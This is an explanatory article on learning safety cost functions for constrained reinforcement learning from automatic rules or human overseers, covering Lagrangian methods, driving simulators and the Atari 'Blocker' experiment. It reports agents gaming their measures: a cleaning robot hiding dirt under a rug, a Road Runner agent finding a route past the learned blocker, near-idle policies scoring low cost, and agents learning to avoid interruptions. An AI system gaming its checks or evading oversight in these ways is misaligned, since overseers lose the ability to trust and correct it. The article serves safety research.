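# Learning a safety cost function from automatic feedback or from a human watching training

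## What is a safety cost function, and why learn it from feedback?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action that measures how well it is doing, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn higher numbers. The method has produced programs that play Go better than any human and controllers for complicated robots. But the agent has to try actions to find out where they lead, and some of them will be dangerous.

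A safety cost function is one standard tool for training an agent to behave safely. It is a scoring rule that penalises unsafe behaviour, separate from the score for doing the task. When engineers can write this rule down, training the agent becomes a well-studied optimisation problem. When they cannot, they can try to learn the rule from labels that mark which stretches of the agent's behaviour were safe. These labels can come from an automatic system or from a person who watches the agent train.

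### A car that learns to drive

At each moment, a car in a driving simulator is in some state, which includes its position, its speed and the positions of the traffic around it. The agent picks an action, such as braking or steering left, and the simulator works out the next state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it observes. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training means adjusting the numbers inside it. One run produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions, and a segment is a continuous stretch of that trajectory, such as the ten seconds of an overtaking manoeuvre.

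The reward is the number that the agent receives at each step, and training pushes the policy towards a larger total. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives the time a car takes to reach its destination as an example of a reward that is easy to define. But a policy that only minimises this time will squeeze into small gaps and run red lights if that is faster, because the reward doesn't penalise either.

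Subtracting a fine from the reward for every collision tends to work poorly. The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot environments for research on this problem, explains why with the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fixed fine for each crash. If trips pay enough, reckless driving is profitable, and the agent learns to drive recklessly. Ray, Achiam and Amodei make a more general point in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the technical paper behind Safety Gym. A designer may know exactly how safe the car should be and still be unable to work out, before training, which fine will produce that level of safety. Too small a fine gives an unsafe car, while with too large a fine the agent may learn nothing at all, since it can avoid every fine by not driving.

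### Keeping cost apart from reward

Ray and colleagues would rather have the designer choose the outcome, for instance an acceptable rate of collisions, and leave the algorithm to find the fine that achieves it. The formal version of this idea is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward function. The constrained version adds a cost function c(s, a), which assigns a safety cost to each state s and action a, and a cost limit d, the largest expected total cost that a policy may incur. The problem is then to find the policy π that solves

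maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where R(π) is the expected total reward and C(π) the expected total cost of a trajectory under that policy. (Many versions discount later steps, so that they count for a little less.)

In the simplest case, which is the default in Safety Gym, the cost is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for any other, so the total cost is the number of unsafe steps. In a run of 1,000 steps, a cost limit of 25 permits 25 unsafe steps on average, and a limit of 0 permits none. Because the limit applies to the average, a policy can meet it even if some runs go far over. Limiting the average is standard, but Ray and colleagues mention stricter variants that cap the probability of a run with a very high total cost or set a separate limit in every state.

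Separating cost from reward has other advantages. Once a system is safe enough, making it safer usually brings little benefit. A limit on cost expresses this directly, whereas a fixed penalty keeps pushing the policy towards caution however safe it already is. Ray and colleagues also conjecture that costs transfer between tasks better than rewards do. A rule against striking people is relevant whatever a factory robot is assembling, while a reward for assembling one product may be useless for the next.

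### How the algorithm finds the fine

The most common technique attaches a weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, to the cost and trains the policy to maximise R − λC. After each round of training, the algorithm compares the average cost with the limit and adjusts the weight:

new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (C − d)),

where η is a small step size. While the policy costs more than the limit allows, the bracket is positive and λ rises, so unsafe steps weigh more heavily in the next round. When the cost falls below the limit, λ falls too, and the policy can go back to gaining speed. The maximum with zero stops λ from turning negative, which would amount to paying the car for danger.

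Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start λ at 1 with a step size of 0.035 and use 25 as one of their cost limits. With these settings, if the car averages 45 unsafe steps per run in the first round, λ rises to 1 + 0.035 × (45 − 25) = 1.7. If the average is 35 in the next round, λ rises to 2.05, and if the average then drops to 15, λ falls back to 1.7. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, divide the whole objective by 1 + λ to keep training stable, so the weights on reward and cost always add up to one. On that scale, the weight on cost in the example moves from 50% to 63%, then 67%, then back to 63%.

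Ray and colleagues combined this technique with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update, to make PPO-Lagrangian. They tested it in 18 Safety Gym environments and measured its reward and its cost above the limit relative to plain PPO, which ignores cost and scores 1 on both. PPO-Lagrangian cut the excess cost to 0.026, but its reward fell to 0.24. The method from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which calculates the penalty from scratch at every update, kept 0.784 of the reward but left 0.593 of the excess cost.

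PPO-Lagrangian has weaknesses even when the cost function is perfect. The multiplier λ builds up from past violations, so it reacts late. Stooke and colleagues saw the cost overshoot the limit or swing around it in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried, so the agent kept breaking the limit during training. They damped the swings by making λ respond to the current size of the violation and to how fast the cost is rising. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) applies a more elaborate controller to the same problem. According to the documentation on Lagrangian methods for OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, a large starting value or step size for λ can leave the agent with little reward, while small ones can let it violate the constraint.

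Spoor and colleagues made 2,480 training runs on eight tasks and found no way of setting λ that was best on all of them. On one navigation task with a cost limit of 25, all three methods they compared finished above the limit, with average costs of 25.5, 25.5 and 30.8. So when a policy trained on a learned cost function exceeds its limit, the cost function is not necessarily the cause.

### Why nobody can simply write the cost function

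All of this assumes that somebody has supplied c(s, a). That is trivial in Safety Gym, because the researchers built the environment and the simulator tracks every hazard. It is much harder on a road. Collisions are easy to count, but a car can drive dangerously for a long time before it hits anything, and Chirra and colleagues say a cost function should catch behaviour such as aggressive lane changes and risky overtaking. A rule against aggressive lane changes would have to account for the gap, the speed of the car behind, whether that car has to brake, and whether the road is wet. Each of these needs a number, and the agent receives no penalty for driving badly in any case the rule leaves out.

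Chirra and colleagues note that judgments of safety also vary with individual preference. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, add that uncomfortable manoeuvres are also hard to quantify. For example, a lane change that seems brisk to one passenger may frighten another.

Engineers may have a good safety rule that takes too long to run because it has to account for every nearby vehicle and pedestrian inside a detailed simulator. Training makes this worse because the rule has to run so many times. Spoor and colleagues trained each policy for 35 million steps, on tasks far simpler than traffic. A learned cost function reduces the computation. The slow rule scores a sample of trajectories, and a neural network that imitates it scores the rest.

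Ray and colleagues consider an objection to the whole framework. A badly written cost function produces an unsafe agent just as surely as a badly written reward does, so constraints may only move the specification problem from the reward to the cost function. They answer that the techniques for learning rewards from human data also work for costs. That seems right, but the learned cost function then depends on its labels, and if those are wrong, the agent will respect the wrong limit.

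The main alternative to labels is learning from expert demonstrations, also known as inverse constrained reinforcement learning. An algorithm looks for constraints that would explain why the experts acted as they did. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) point out in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* that these can include constraints the experts could not put into words. This approach needs experts who can do the task in a way the agent can follow, which is a problem when a robot's body differs from a human one. Several different sets of constraints may also fit the same demonstrations.

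### The feedback loop between training rounds

Labelling requires less of a person than either of these. A passenger who could not write a rule for safe overtaking, and perhaps cannot drive, may still recognise a frightening overtake. RLSF, an algorithm by Chirra and colleagues, turns such labels into a cost function by repeating four steps.

1. The agent drives with its current policy for a fixed number of trajectories, and the computer records them together with their rewards.
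2. The algorithm selects some of these trajectories and passes them to an evaluator, meaning whoever or whatever labels the agent's behaviour. The evaluator sees the whole trajectory first and then labels each segment, "unsafe" if an unsafe state occurs anywhere in it and "safe" otherwise.
3. The algorithm refits the cost function, a neural network, to the labels it has gathered so far.
4. The refitted cost function assigns costs to all the recorded trajectories, including those that the evaluator never saw, and PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy. Then the agent drives again.

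Labelling happens between rounds because the agent may have to act in real time and cannot wait for a label on each move. It has to be repeated because the policy keeps changing. A car that can barely hold its lane never overtakes, so the first batch of labels includes no overtaking, and the cost function's estimates are only guesses when a better policy starts to overtake.

The evaluator marks a segment as unsafe only after the car has driven it. The loop therefore suits simulators and other settings where mistakes during training are acceptable. Elsewhere, someone has to block dangerous actions before they happen.

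Chirra and colleagues also assume that the cost limit is known, so only the cost function has to be learned, and that the evaluator's labels reflect a true cost, which the learned function should recover. Experimenters can check the learned function against the true cost on a benchmark, where they know it, but nobody knows the true cost on a real road. If two careful observers disagree about the same lane change, there may not be a single true cost to find.

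### Two kinds of evaluator

The evaluator can be a machine or a person. System-generated feedback consists of safety labels that a simulator, rule, sensor or model produces automatically. Human observer feedback comes from a person who watches the agent during training, and it can be labels, stops, interventions or comparisons between runs.

In the loop above, the learning algorithm handles automatic and human feedback in the same way, because it receives only a segment and the word "safe" or "unsafe". The difference matters a lot to whoever sets up the training, and which kind they can use depends on why the cost function was missing. If a rule exists but runs too slowly, a program can apply it to a sample of trajectories, and no person needs to watch. If nobody can write the rule, the judgment has to come from somewhere else, usually a person. Because people's time is scarce, Chirra and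 colleagues try to keep the number of questions small. They also ask for a verdict of safe or unsafe instead of a score, because people give numerical ratings less consistently.

Yet all the labels in their experiments came from a script, which used the benchmark's own cost function to answer as a faultless evaluator would. The authors leave tests with real people to future work. Their results are good evidence that the loop can produce safe policies from accurate labels, but much weaker evidence that a person watching a screen can provide such labels. Simulated humans are common in this field, so it always matters who or what gave the labels.

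The choice between an automatic system and a person watching training depends on what each can report about safety, how each tends to go wrong, what each costs, and whether an AI model can now do the watching instead.

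## What can an automatic system report about safety?

An automatic system can report anything that someone has defined and that a program or sensor can measure. In practice this means contacts, positions, speeds and distances, and whether a run breaks a specification that an engineer has written in a formal language. (Vision-language models can also score images for danger, but they judge rather than measure, and a later section covers them.)

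### The simulator's own cost

A simulator tracks the exact position and speed of every object. The simplest evaluator is therefore a line of code that reads this state at each step and outputs 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe. The designer has to specify beforehand which objects and events count. Chirra and colleagues take most of their test tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, and its rules are short:

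- In the Circle task, a robot earns reward by circling the origin quickly, and each step at |x| ≥ 0.7 costs 1.
- In the velocity tasks, a simulated animal or humanoid earns reward by running, and each step above half its unconstrained top speed costs 1.
- In the Goal and Push tasks, a robot travels to a target or pushes a block there, and each collision with an obstacle costs 1.

These rules are exact, but they don't necessarily describe danger well. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page, the top speed is the speed the robot reached after a million steps of ordinary PPO training (Chirra and colleagues give ten million). Between two versions of the benchmark, the limit for the swimming robot rose from 0.048 to 0.228, while the limit for the humanoid fell from 2.35 to 1.41. Such limits reflect how fast a trained robot ran, which has little to do with the speed at which it would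 fall over or hurt someone. The first obstacle level of the Goal task also contains a vase that, according to Safety-Gymnasium, plays no part in the cost, so an agent could knock it over in every run and still have a total cost of zero.

### Traffic rules in code

Rules that combine several measurements can capture more than contact. NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned driving manoeuvres, uses vehicle outlines and a road map. *FlowR2A* (2026), a paper on driving planners, describes NAVSIM's rules. A collision counts only if the car is at fault, meaning it hits something with its front, hits a stopped object, or collides sideways while straddling lanes or outside the drivable area. An at-fault collision with another road user scores 0, one with a static object scores 0.5, and anything else scores 1. A separate time-to-collision rule projects the car forward for one second at its current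 speed and heading, and gives 0 if the projected car would collide at fault.

That one-second threshold is a choice, and there is no obviously correct value. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) avoids picking a single value. It trains driving policies with a penalty for a short time to collision and draws the threshold at random from between 0 and 10 seconds. It also draws the speed limit at random, from between 5 and 50.

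### The proximity rule in the Driver simulator

A rule from one of Chirra and colleagues' own experiments shows how much such a formula leaves out. They used Driver, a small highway simulator that Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022), in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, had already adapted for learning constraints. The agent pays a cost for leaving the road, reversing, speeding, or getting too close to another car. It is too close when

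exp(−b(c₁dx² + c₂dy²) + ba) ≥ 0.4,

where dx is the sideways distance to the other car, dy is the distance along the road, a = 0.01, b = 30, c₁ = 10 and c₂ = 2.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives −30(10dx² + 2dy²) + 0.3 ≥ −0.916, which rearranges to

10dx² + 2dy² ≤ 0.0405.

This is an ellipse around the neighbouring car. Setting dy to zero gives its reach to each side, √(0.0405/10) ≈ 0.064. Setting dx to zero gives its reach ahead and behind, √(0.0405/2) ≈ 0.142. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) describes a version of the simulator with lane centres 0.17 apart. With that spacing, the ellipse extends a little over a third of the way to the centre of the next lane, so two cars driving side by side in their own lanes incur no safety cost, which seems right.

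Suppose the agent cuts in from the next lane and ends up directly in front of another car, never closer than 0.15 along the road. The left-hand side of the rule is exp(−30 × 2 × 0.15² + 0.3) ≈ 0.35 at the end of the manoeuvre and lower while the cars are in different lanes, so the cost is 0 throughout. With a gap of 0.14, the value would have been 0.42 and the cost 1.

The rule's only inputs are dx and dy, so it gives the same result whether the agent changes lanes gently or swerves at the last moment. An engineer could add terms for steering and closing speed, each with its own threshold. But a lane change is aggressive partly because of its effect on the driver behind. That effect can't be measured here, because the other cars follow fixed paths with a little random noise and never brake for the agent.

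The size of the zone is also a choice. Lindner and colleagues used c₁ = 4 and c₂ = 1, and included the result in a weighted sum of violations without applying a separate cut-off to it. With those constants and the 0.4 threshold, the ellipse would extend 0.10 to each side and 0.20 ahead and behind, and the same lane change would count as unsafe.

### Sensors that stop the run

A physical robot has no simulator state to read, but it may have a bumper switch, or a distance sensor that cuts the power when something comes closer than a limit the engineer sets. The log shows only that the run stopped and when.

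*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) imitated such a monitor with a script. The script cut off a recording of a highway drive when the car came within 0.2 units of another vehicle, and a recording of a robot arm when the end of the arm entered a sphere around a hazard. The data contain nothing after the first violation, so they can't show whether a near miss would have become a crash. The label also doesn't identify the action that caused the violation, which may have come many steps earlier.

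Some simulators stop agents as well. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a car that collides, leaves the road or runs a red light freezes in place and becomes an obstacle for the other agents.

### Monitors for written specifications

Some safety requirements apply to a whole run instead of a single moment. For example, a car might have to keep its distance until it has left the motorway. Engineers can write such requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". A program called a monitor checks the recorded signals against the formula and outputs a number called the robustness. As *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) explains, a positive value means that the run satisfies the formula with some margin, and a negative value means that the run violates it.

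A requirement might be that the gap to the car ahead is always more than 10 metres. If the gap measures 14, 12, 9 and 11 metres at four successive steps, the margins are 4, 2, −1 and 1. The robustness of an "always" requirement is the smallest margin, so here it is −1, and the car has broken the rule by one metre. For an "eventually" requirement, the robustness would be the largest margin, which is 4.

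The feedback loop needs only a verdict of safe or unsafe, which the sign provides. The size can also distinguish a scrape from a head-on crash, which a binary label treats alike. For this reason, *RefineDrive* (2026) builds a graded safety score from the smallest margin in each run and the time of the first violation.

A monitor may not be able to compute the final robustness until a run ends. After the first two steps of the example, the final robustness can be at most 2, but it could still be much lower. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) handles unfinished runs by computing an interval that must contain the final value. The delay matters less when labelling happens between training rounds, since the runs are over by then.

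A formal specification can also be used to build a shield, a program that overrides an action before it breaks the specification. The engineer must then also specify assumptions about how the environment behaves. If these are wrong, the shield may become too conservative or block useful actions, according to *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Both monitoring and shielding also depend on the engineer choosing the right thresholds. For example, if the engineer sets a minimum distance of 10 metres and the road is icy, the monitor will report a comfortable margin even though the car can't stop in time.

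### Collision costs come too late

If contact defines the cost, a car heading for a wall at full speed incurs no cost until it touches the wall. The racing task in Safety-Gymnasium's *Formula One* defines cost this way. *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) calls such a cost reactive, and the multiplier λ responds slowly, which adds to the delay.

The learning algorithm makes up for some of this. PPO-Lagrangian trains a second network, the cost critic, to predict how much cost will follow from each state. After a collision, the critic raises its prediction for the states that led up to it, and the policy learns to avoid them. But the agent has to crash to learn this, and each crash may supply very little data. *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses a simulator that removes a car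 once it collides, so the penalty applies at a single step.

A learned cost function can also fail when unsafe events are rare. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a minimal example with two actions and a cost limit of zero. The safe action earns no reward, while the unsafe one earns a reward of 1 and has a true cost of 1. If the unsafe event never occurred in the training data, the learned function predicts a cost of zero for both actions, and the agent picks the unsafe one. The real violations then raise λ after every round, but the agent's choice stays the same because λ multiplies a predicted cost of zero.

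A cost that arrives before contact helps, and rules can provide one. The Driver ellipse and NAVSIM's projection both do this, although the projection assumes constant speed and heading, so it misses a car that is about to swerve. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) adds an extra cost, based on a memory of earlier experience, that gives the agent a signal before it reaches a hazard. Replacing this extra cost with a constant did not work as well, and a constant of 5 led to more frequent violations than a constant of 3.

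### Why learn a cost that a system can already compute?

When a fast rule in a simulator can compute the cost, using its output directly in PPO-Lagrangian is better than learning a cost function.

Learning a cost function from an automatic rule can save computation, but only if the rule takes much longer to run than a neural network and the learned function can replace it on most trajectories. Chirra and colleagues sent the evaluator only thousands of the tens of thousands of trajectories that an agent generates. Their experiments don't demonstrate any saving in computation, though, because the rules in these benchmarks are trivial to evaluate. The Driver rule, for example, takes one line of arithmetic. When the rule is more complex, it is worth comparing its running time with the network's before training.

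Another reason is that a measurement may exist only in the simulator. The simulator provides the exact distance to every obstacle, whereas a real robot must rely on its own sensors. A neural network can learn to predict the simulator's safety feedback from those sensor readings alone, and can then run where the simulator's internal state is unavailable.

In related work, Chirra and colleagues learned a cost function while training Point, a simple robot. The function's inputs described only the surroundings, such as the direction of obstacles, and not the robot's body. They then used it unchanged to train Doggo, which is much harder to control. On the Circle task, Doggo broke the boundary rule in 0.18% of steps with the transferred function and 0.63% with the true cost, but it earned less reward with the transferred function (2.00 against 2.69). On the Goal task, where the cost limit was 40,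 its average cost was 37.3 with the transferred function and 40.9 with the true one, and the transferred function again led to less reward. These results are encouraging, but each condition had only three runs and both robots were simulated. Real hardware would add sensor noise that was absent from the function's training data.

Recorded data can also lack safety costs, for example when a company logged its robots' movements without safety instruments. Gelo and colleagues argue that having experts label every step afterwards is impractical at scale.

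Finally, the system may report only that a run failed. Gelo and colleagues trained a model to spread each stop label over the steps before it. In the highway task, the cost predicted with the raw labels stayed near zero even when the car was dangerously close to others, while the learned costs rose gradually as the car approached traffic. Across the highway and robot-arm tasks, the method cut violation rates to roughly a fifth, using labels that the script generated.

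*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) argues that detecting harm is a narrower job than specifying behaviour. A monitor can detect that something irreversible has happened without encoding which actions lead there or what the agent should do instead. This is a reply to the basic objection that the approach is circular, because whoever builds a danger detector must already know what danger is and could presumably write the rule themselves.

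In one of Gallego's experiments, a language model had to move through a grid where pushing a box into a corner was irreversible. After each step it received a single bit marking the step as dangerous or not. From these bits the model inferred that entering certain cells from the north was dangerous, and it wrote itself a rule saying so. The method produces written instructions instead of a cost function, but the argument applies to both. A script derived the bits from a hidden score, so somebody had written the safety objective. Still, the reply seems right where harm is easy to recognise but its causes are hard to identify.

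None of this helps the cost function recognize unsafe behavior that the evaluator misses. A cost function trained on labels from the Driver rule can at best reproduce the rule's ellipse, so it will also miss the aggressive lane change outside the ellipse.

### When an agent meets the measure and misses the point

A cost figure needs to be reported with a measure of progress, because a policy can keep its cost low by doing very little. Training pushes a policy towards any gap in its rules that improves its score, and this one is the easiest to find, since a parked car hits nothing. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, added a bonus based on camera images to PPO-Lagrangian and tested it in a driving simulator. In the hardest setting, the share of runs that exceeded four times the cost limit fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. But 28.6% of the runs with the bonus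 had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% for ordinary PPO-Lagrangian, so some of the improvement may come from cars that barely drove. On a racing track, none of the policies they evaluated completed a single stage of the route, and the lower costs largely reflected shorter distances.

As *DriveFuture* (2026) notes, the NAVSIM benchmark deliberately ignores collisions that are not the car's fault, because the other vehicles don't react to it. This reasonably avoids blaming the car for an artefact of the simulation, but under the written rules, a car that brakes hard for no reason and gets hit from behind keeps a perfect collision score. The newer version also changes a failed score to a pass wherever the human driver in the recording failed the same test. That removes some unfair penalties, but it also means the agent isn't penalised for driving badly when the human did too.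 Both gaps are visible in the rules, and *DriveFuture* doesn't report a policy that learned to exploit them.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, reports an exploit, although in a toy world and with a sensor that feeds the reward instead of a safety cost. A cleaning robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty. The robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and the sensor counts the cell either way. After 500 training runs, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor but had delivered no dirt to the bin.

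Osei repaired this by adding a cost of 1 for covering dirt and another for finishing with undelivered dirt. In this world, every unit of dirt that leaves the sensor's view is either delivered, covered or still in the robot's hands, so the sensor's gain exactly equals true deliveries plus cost. Trained with these costs and some demonstrations of honest cleaning, the robot stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four units. The repair depended on knowing both ways to cheat. An engineer who trains a car in traffic has no list of the ways it could cheat, and would have to watch what the policy does and add rules as new tricks appear.

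## What can a person watching training report?

A person can report that a manoeuvre was dangerous without having a rule that explains why. This covers cases like the aggressive lane change that stays outside the Driver ellipse. But people react late, miss things, and sometimes step in for reasons unrelated to safety.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, defined danger by this kind of judgment. An action is catastrophic if the person overseeing the agent finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the very start of training. For example, a car may drive too slowly while it is learning, but it must not hit a pedestrian. The overseer only has to decide each case as it comes up, without stating a general principle. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, give the example of an overseer who brakes because a crash feels imminent, without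 calculating how the vehicle will move.

### Four forms of feedback

Human observer feedback takes four main forms, and some are much harder to give than others.

| Form | What the person needs | What it shows about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking an action before it takes effect | Speed, foresight and a safe action to put in its place | This action is unacceptable in this state |
| Stopping a run | Speed and some foresight, but no skill at the task | Danger was present or close when the run stopped |
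| Labelling segments afterwards | The ability to recognise danger in a recording | Something in this segment was unsafe |
| Comparing two runs | The ability to tell which recording is worse | One run was more dangerous, though both may be unacceptable |

Blocking an action gives the most precise label, because the label applies to a single state and action. In many robot experiments, the person also takes over the controls for a while. This shows what to do instead, but it requires skill. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), the person in such systems generally has to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and produce the correction, all at the same time.

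Stopping is easier, since anyone can press an emergency button. But a stop, like an automatic cut-off, prevents anyone from finding out whether the danger was real. Stops can also distort what the agent learns. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that an agent rewarded for finishing its task may learn to avoid interruptions, although some algorithms, such as Q-learning, don't have this problem.

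Someone who labels segments afterwards can use hindsight. If a car cuts in and crashes ten seconds later, the reviewer can go back and mark the cut-in. Labeling a whole segment once is also less work than labeling every state. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes binary ratings as fast and easy to give, but notes that training needs more of them because each one provides little information.

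A person can say which of two runs is safer without setting a threshold for what counts as unsafe, so the comparison can't show where that threshold lies. If one car hits a cyclist and the other hits two, the first is safer but still unacceptable. People also tend to weigh several things at once, and someone may prefer a run because the car arrived early, even though it drove too close to others. As *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) explains, the usual methods for learning constraints from comparisons avoid mixing task performance with safety by collecting separate labels for each.

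### Watching live or reviewing afterwards

Blocking and stopping only work live, so the person has to keep up with the agent and stay alert during long stretches in which nothing happens. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, call this a "human bottleneck", because fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long training can run. The person may also label the same behaviour differently at the end of a shift. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, include the person's knowledge and exhaustion in their formal description of feedback.

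Reviewing recordings between rounds of training removes the time pressure. The reviewer can pause and replay them, and several people can share the work. Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, left a robot to explore a living room while people elsewhere answered occasional questions through a web page. Over eight hours, 40 crowd workers made 453 judgments about which of two states was closer to the robot's goal. The same kind of interface could instead be used to ask which state was more dangerous.

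But reviewing a run afterward can't prevent unsafe behavior during that run. In *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2018) consider most learning from human feedback unsafe for this reason. Balsells and colleagues also list unsafe exploration as a limitation of their system. Unsafe behavior hardly matters in a simulator, so review is usually the better choice there.

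### Two researchers watch Atari

Saunders and colleagues wanted an agent to learn a task without a single catastrophe. Ordinary trial and error can't achieve this, so they put a person between the agent and the game. At each step, the person saw the screen and the agent's proposed action. If the action was catastrophic, the person blocked it, the game received a safe action instead, and the agent received a penalty. The computer stored every state, the proposed action, and whether the person blocked it.

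Saunders and Sastry, who co-wrote the paper, oversaw the first 4.5 hours of training, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up. The team then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the two overseers' decisions, and tuned it to block some safe actions rather than miss a catastrophic one. The Blocker took over for another 12 to 24 hours with the game at full speed.

The Blocker is close to a learned cost function, except that it vetoes unsafe actions instead of assigning them a cost.

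Nobody minds if an Atari character dies, so the researchers had to declare certain outcomes catastrophic:

- In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen.
- In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, the agent must not lose a life on the first level, which mostly means staying away from the Coyote.

Without oversight, an agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, the agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about one death every 10,000 frames.

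An earlier attempt at Road Runner went much worse. In this game, an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it can earn more points than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare until the agent found another way after 16 million frames. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The Blocker presumably failed because this position looked different from its training examples.

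The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labelling mistakes in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker. After they retrained it, the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The two people labelling had designed the experiment and chosen the definition of danger themselves, yet they still made errors that mattered. The agent had a strong incentive to find whatever the Blocker missed, and it had millions of frames to do so.

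### Does the agent still need blocking once it has learned?

The team also tested whether a penalty alone would prevent catastrophes. A person blocked catastrophes at first. After that, the agent was free to cause them but received a large penalty for each one. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain in the rest of the game. The algorithm for Space Invaders capped all rewards and penalties at 1, so a penalty of that size was impossible there. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they did not stop entirely in any of the three games.

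In Pong the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Once the agent avoided the forbidden zone, it no longer received the penalties that had trained it to stay away. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. The researchers confirmed the explanation by counting how often an agent under the Blocker attempted catastrophes. It made about 0.012 attempts per game during normal training. This fell to 0.003 when they switched learning off, and to zero when they also made the agent always pick its most likely action.

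A policy that has become safe under a learned cost function could presumably relapse in the same way, because PPO-Lagrangian penalises unsafe actions without blocking them.

The Blocker transferred well in Pong. Saunders and colleagues applied it to agents with other network designs, to an agent with a different learning algorithm, and to one that they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It blocked every catastrophe, and all of the agents could still master the game. Human judgments about one agent's actions can therefore be used to block catastrophes by other agents, at least when the danger is as simple as a paddle in the wrong place.

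The experiment showed that a classifier can learn to recognize a danger from the actions a person blocked. But a programmer could have written the Pong rule as a threshold on the paddle's height, so the experiment didn't test whether people can catch dangers that no one knows how to define. The catastrophes also all occurred at the start of the game, and the researchers estimated that a person could have to watch a harder game for at least a year.

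### Harms whose cause lies far back

Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes they call locally avoidable, which a correction at the last moment can prevent. In Pong, the paddle can always move up just before it enters the forbidden zone. Losing a point is different, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier, when the ball was at the other end of the screen. To prevent lost points, an overseer would have to be good at Pong. Driving involves both kinds of harm. A driver can brake in time for a pedestrian at the kerb, but not always for one who steps out in front of a car that is already going too fast.

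Xu and colleagues tested this with a simulated puck that had to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In one version, the puck could stop within a single step. In the other, it had the same top speed but much weaker brakes and needed 13 steps to stop. Their version of the 2017 method, which checks only the current action, worked well with the strong brakes but often intervened too late with the weak ones.

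Xu and colleagues' solution is to have the person label only the obstacle itself as unsafe, without working out which earlier actions lead there. The agent learns a model of how its actions change the world and uses it to predict the next several steps before it acts. If the classifier flags any of those steps as unsafe, the system replaces the action. With this change, catastrophes were close to zero in both versions of the puck task. The method works only as well as the model predicts. The system also has to look far enough ahead, and Xu and colleagues admit that choosing the distance requires some understanding of the task.

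A person can't block an action that happens faster than they can react. A game can be slowed down to give them more time, but this also slows training, and it can't be done on a real road.

### When would people press stop?

Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a formula for when an observer stops a run. The observer looks ahead, estimates how much cost the agent is about to incur, and becomes more likely to stop it as that estimate rises:

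P(stop) = 1 − exp(−α × E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)]).

The term E[…] is the expected future cost from the current state if the agent keeps following its policy, or the policy the observer believes it has. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much distant danger counts, and α sets how readily the observer reacts to danger in general.

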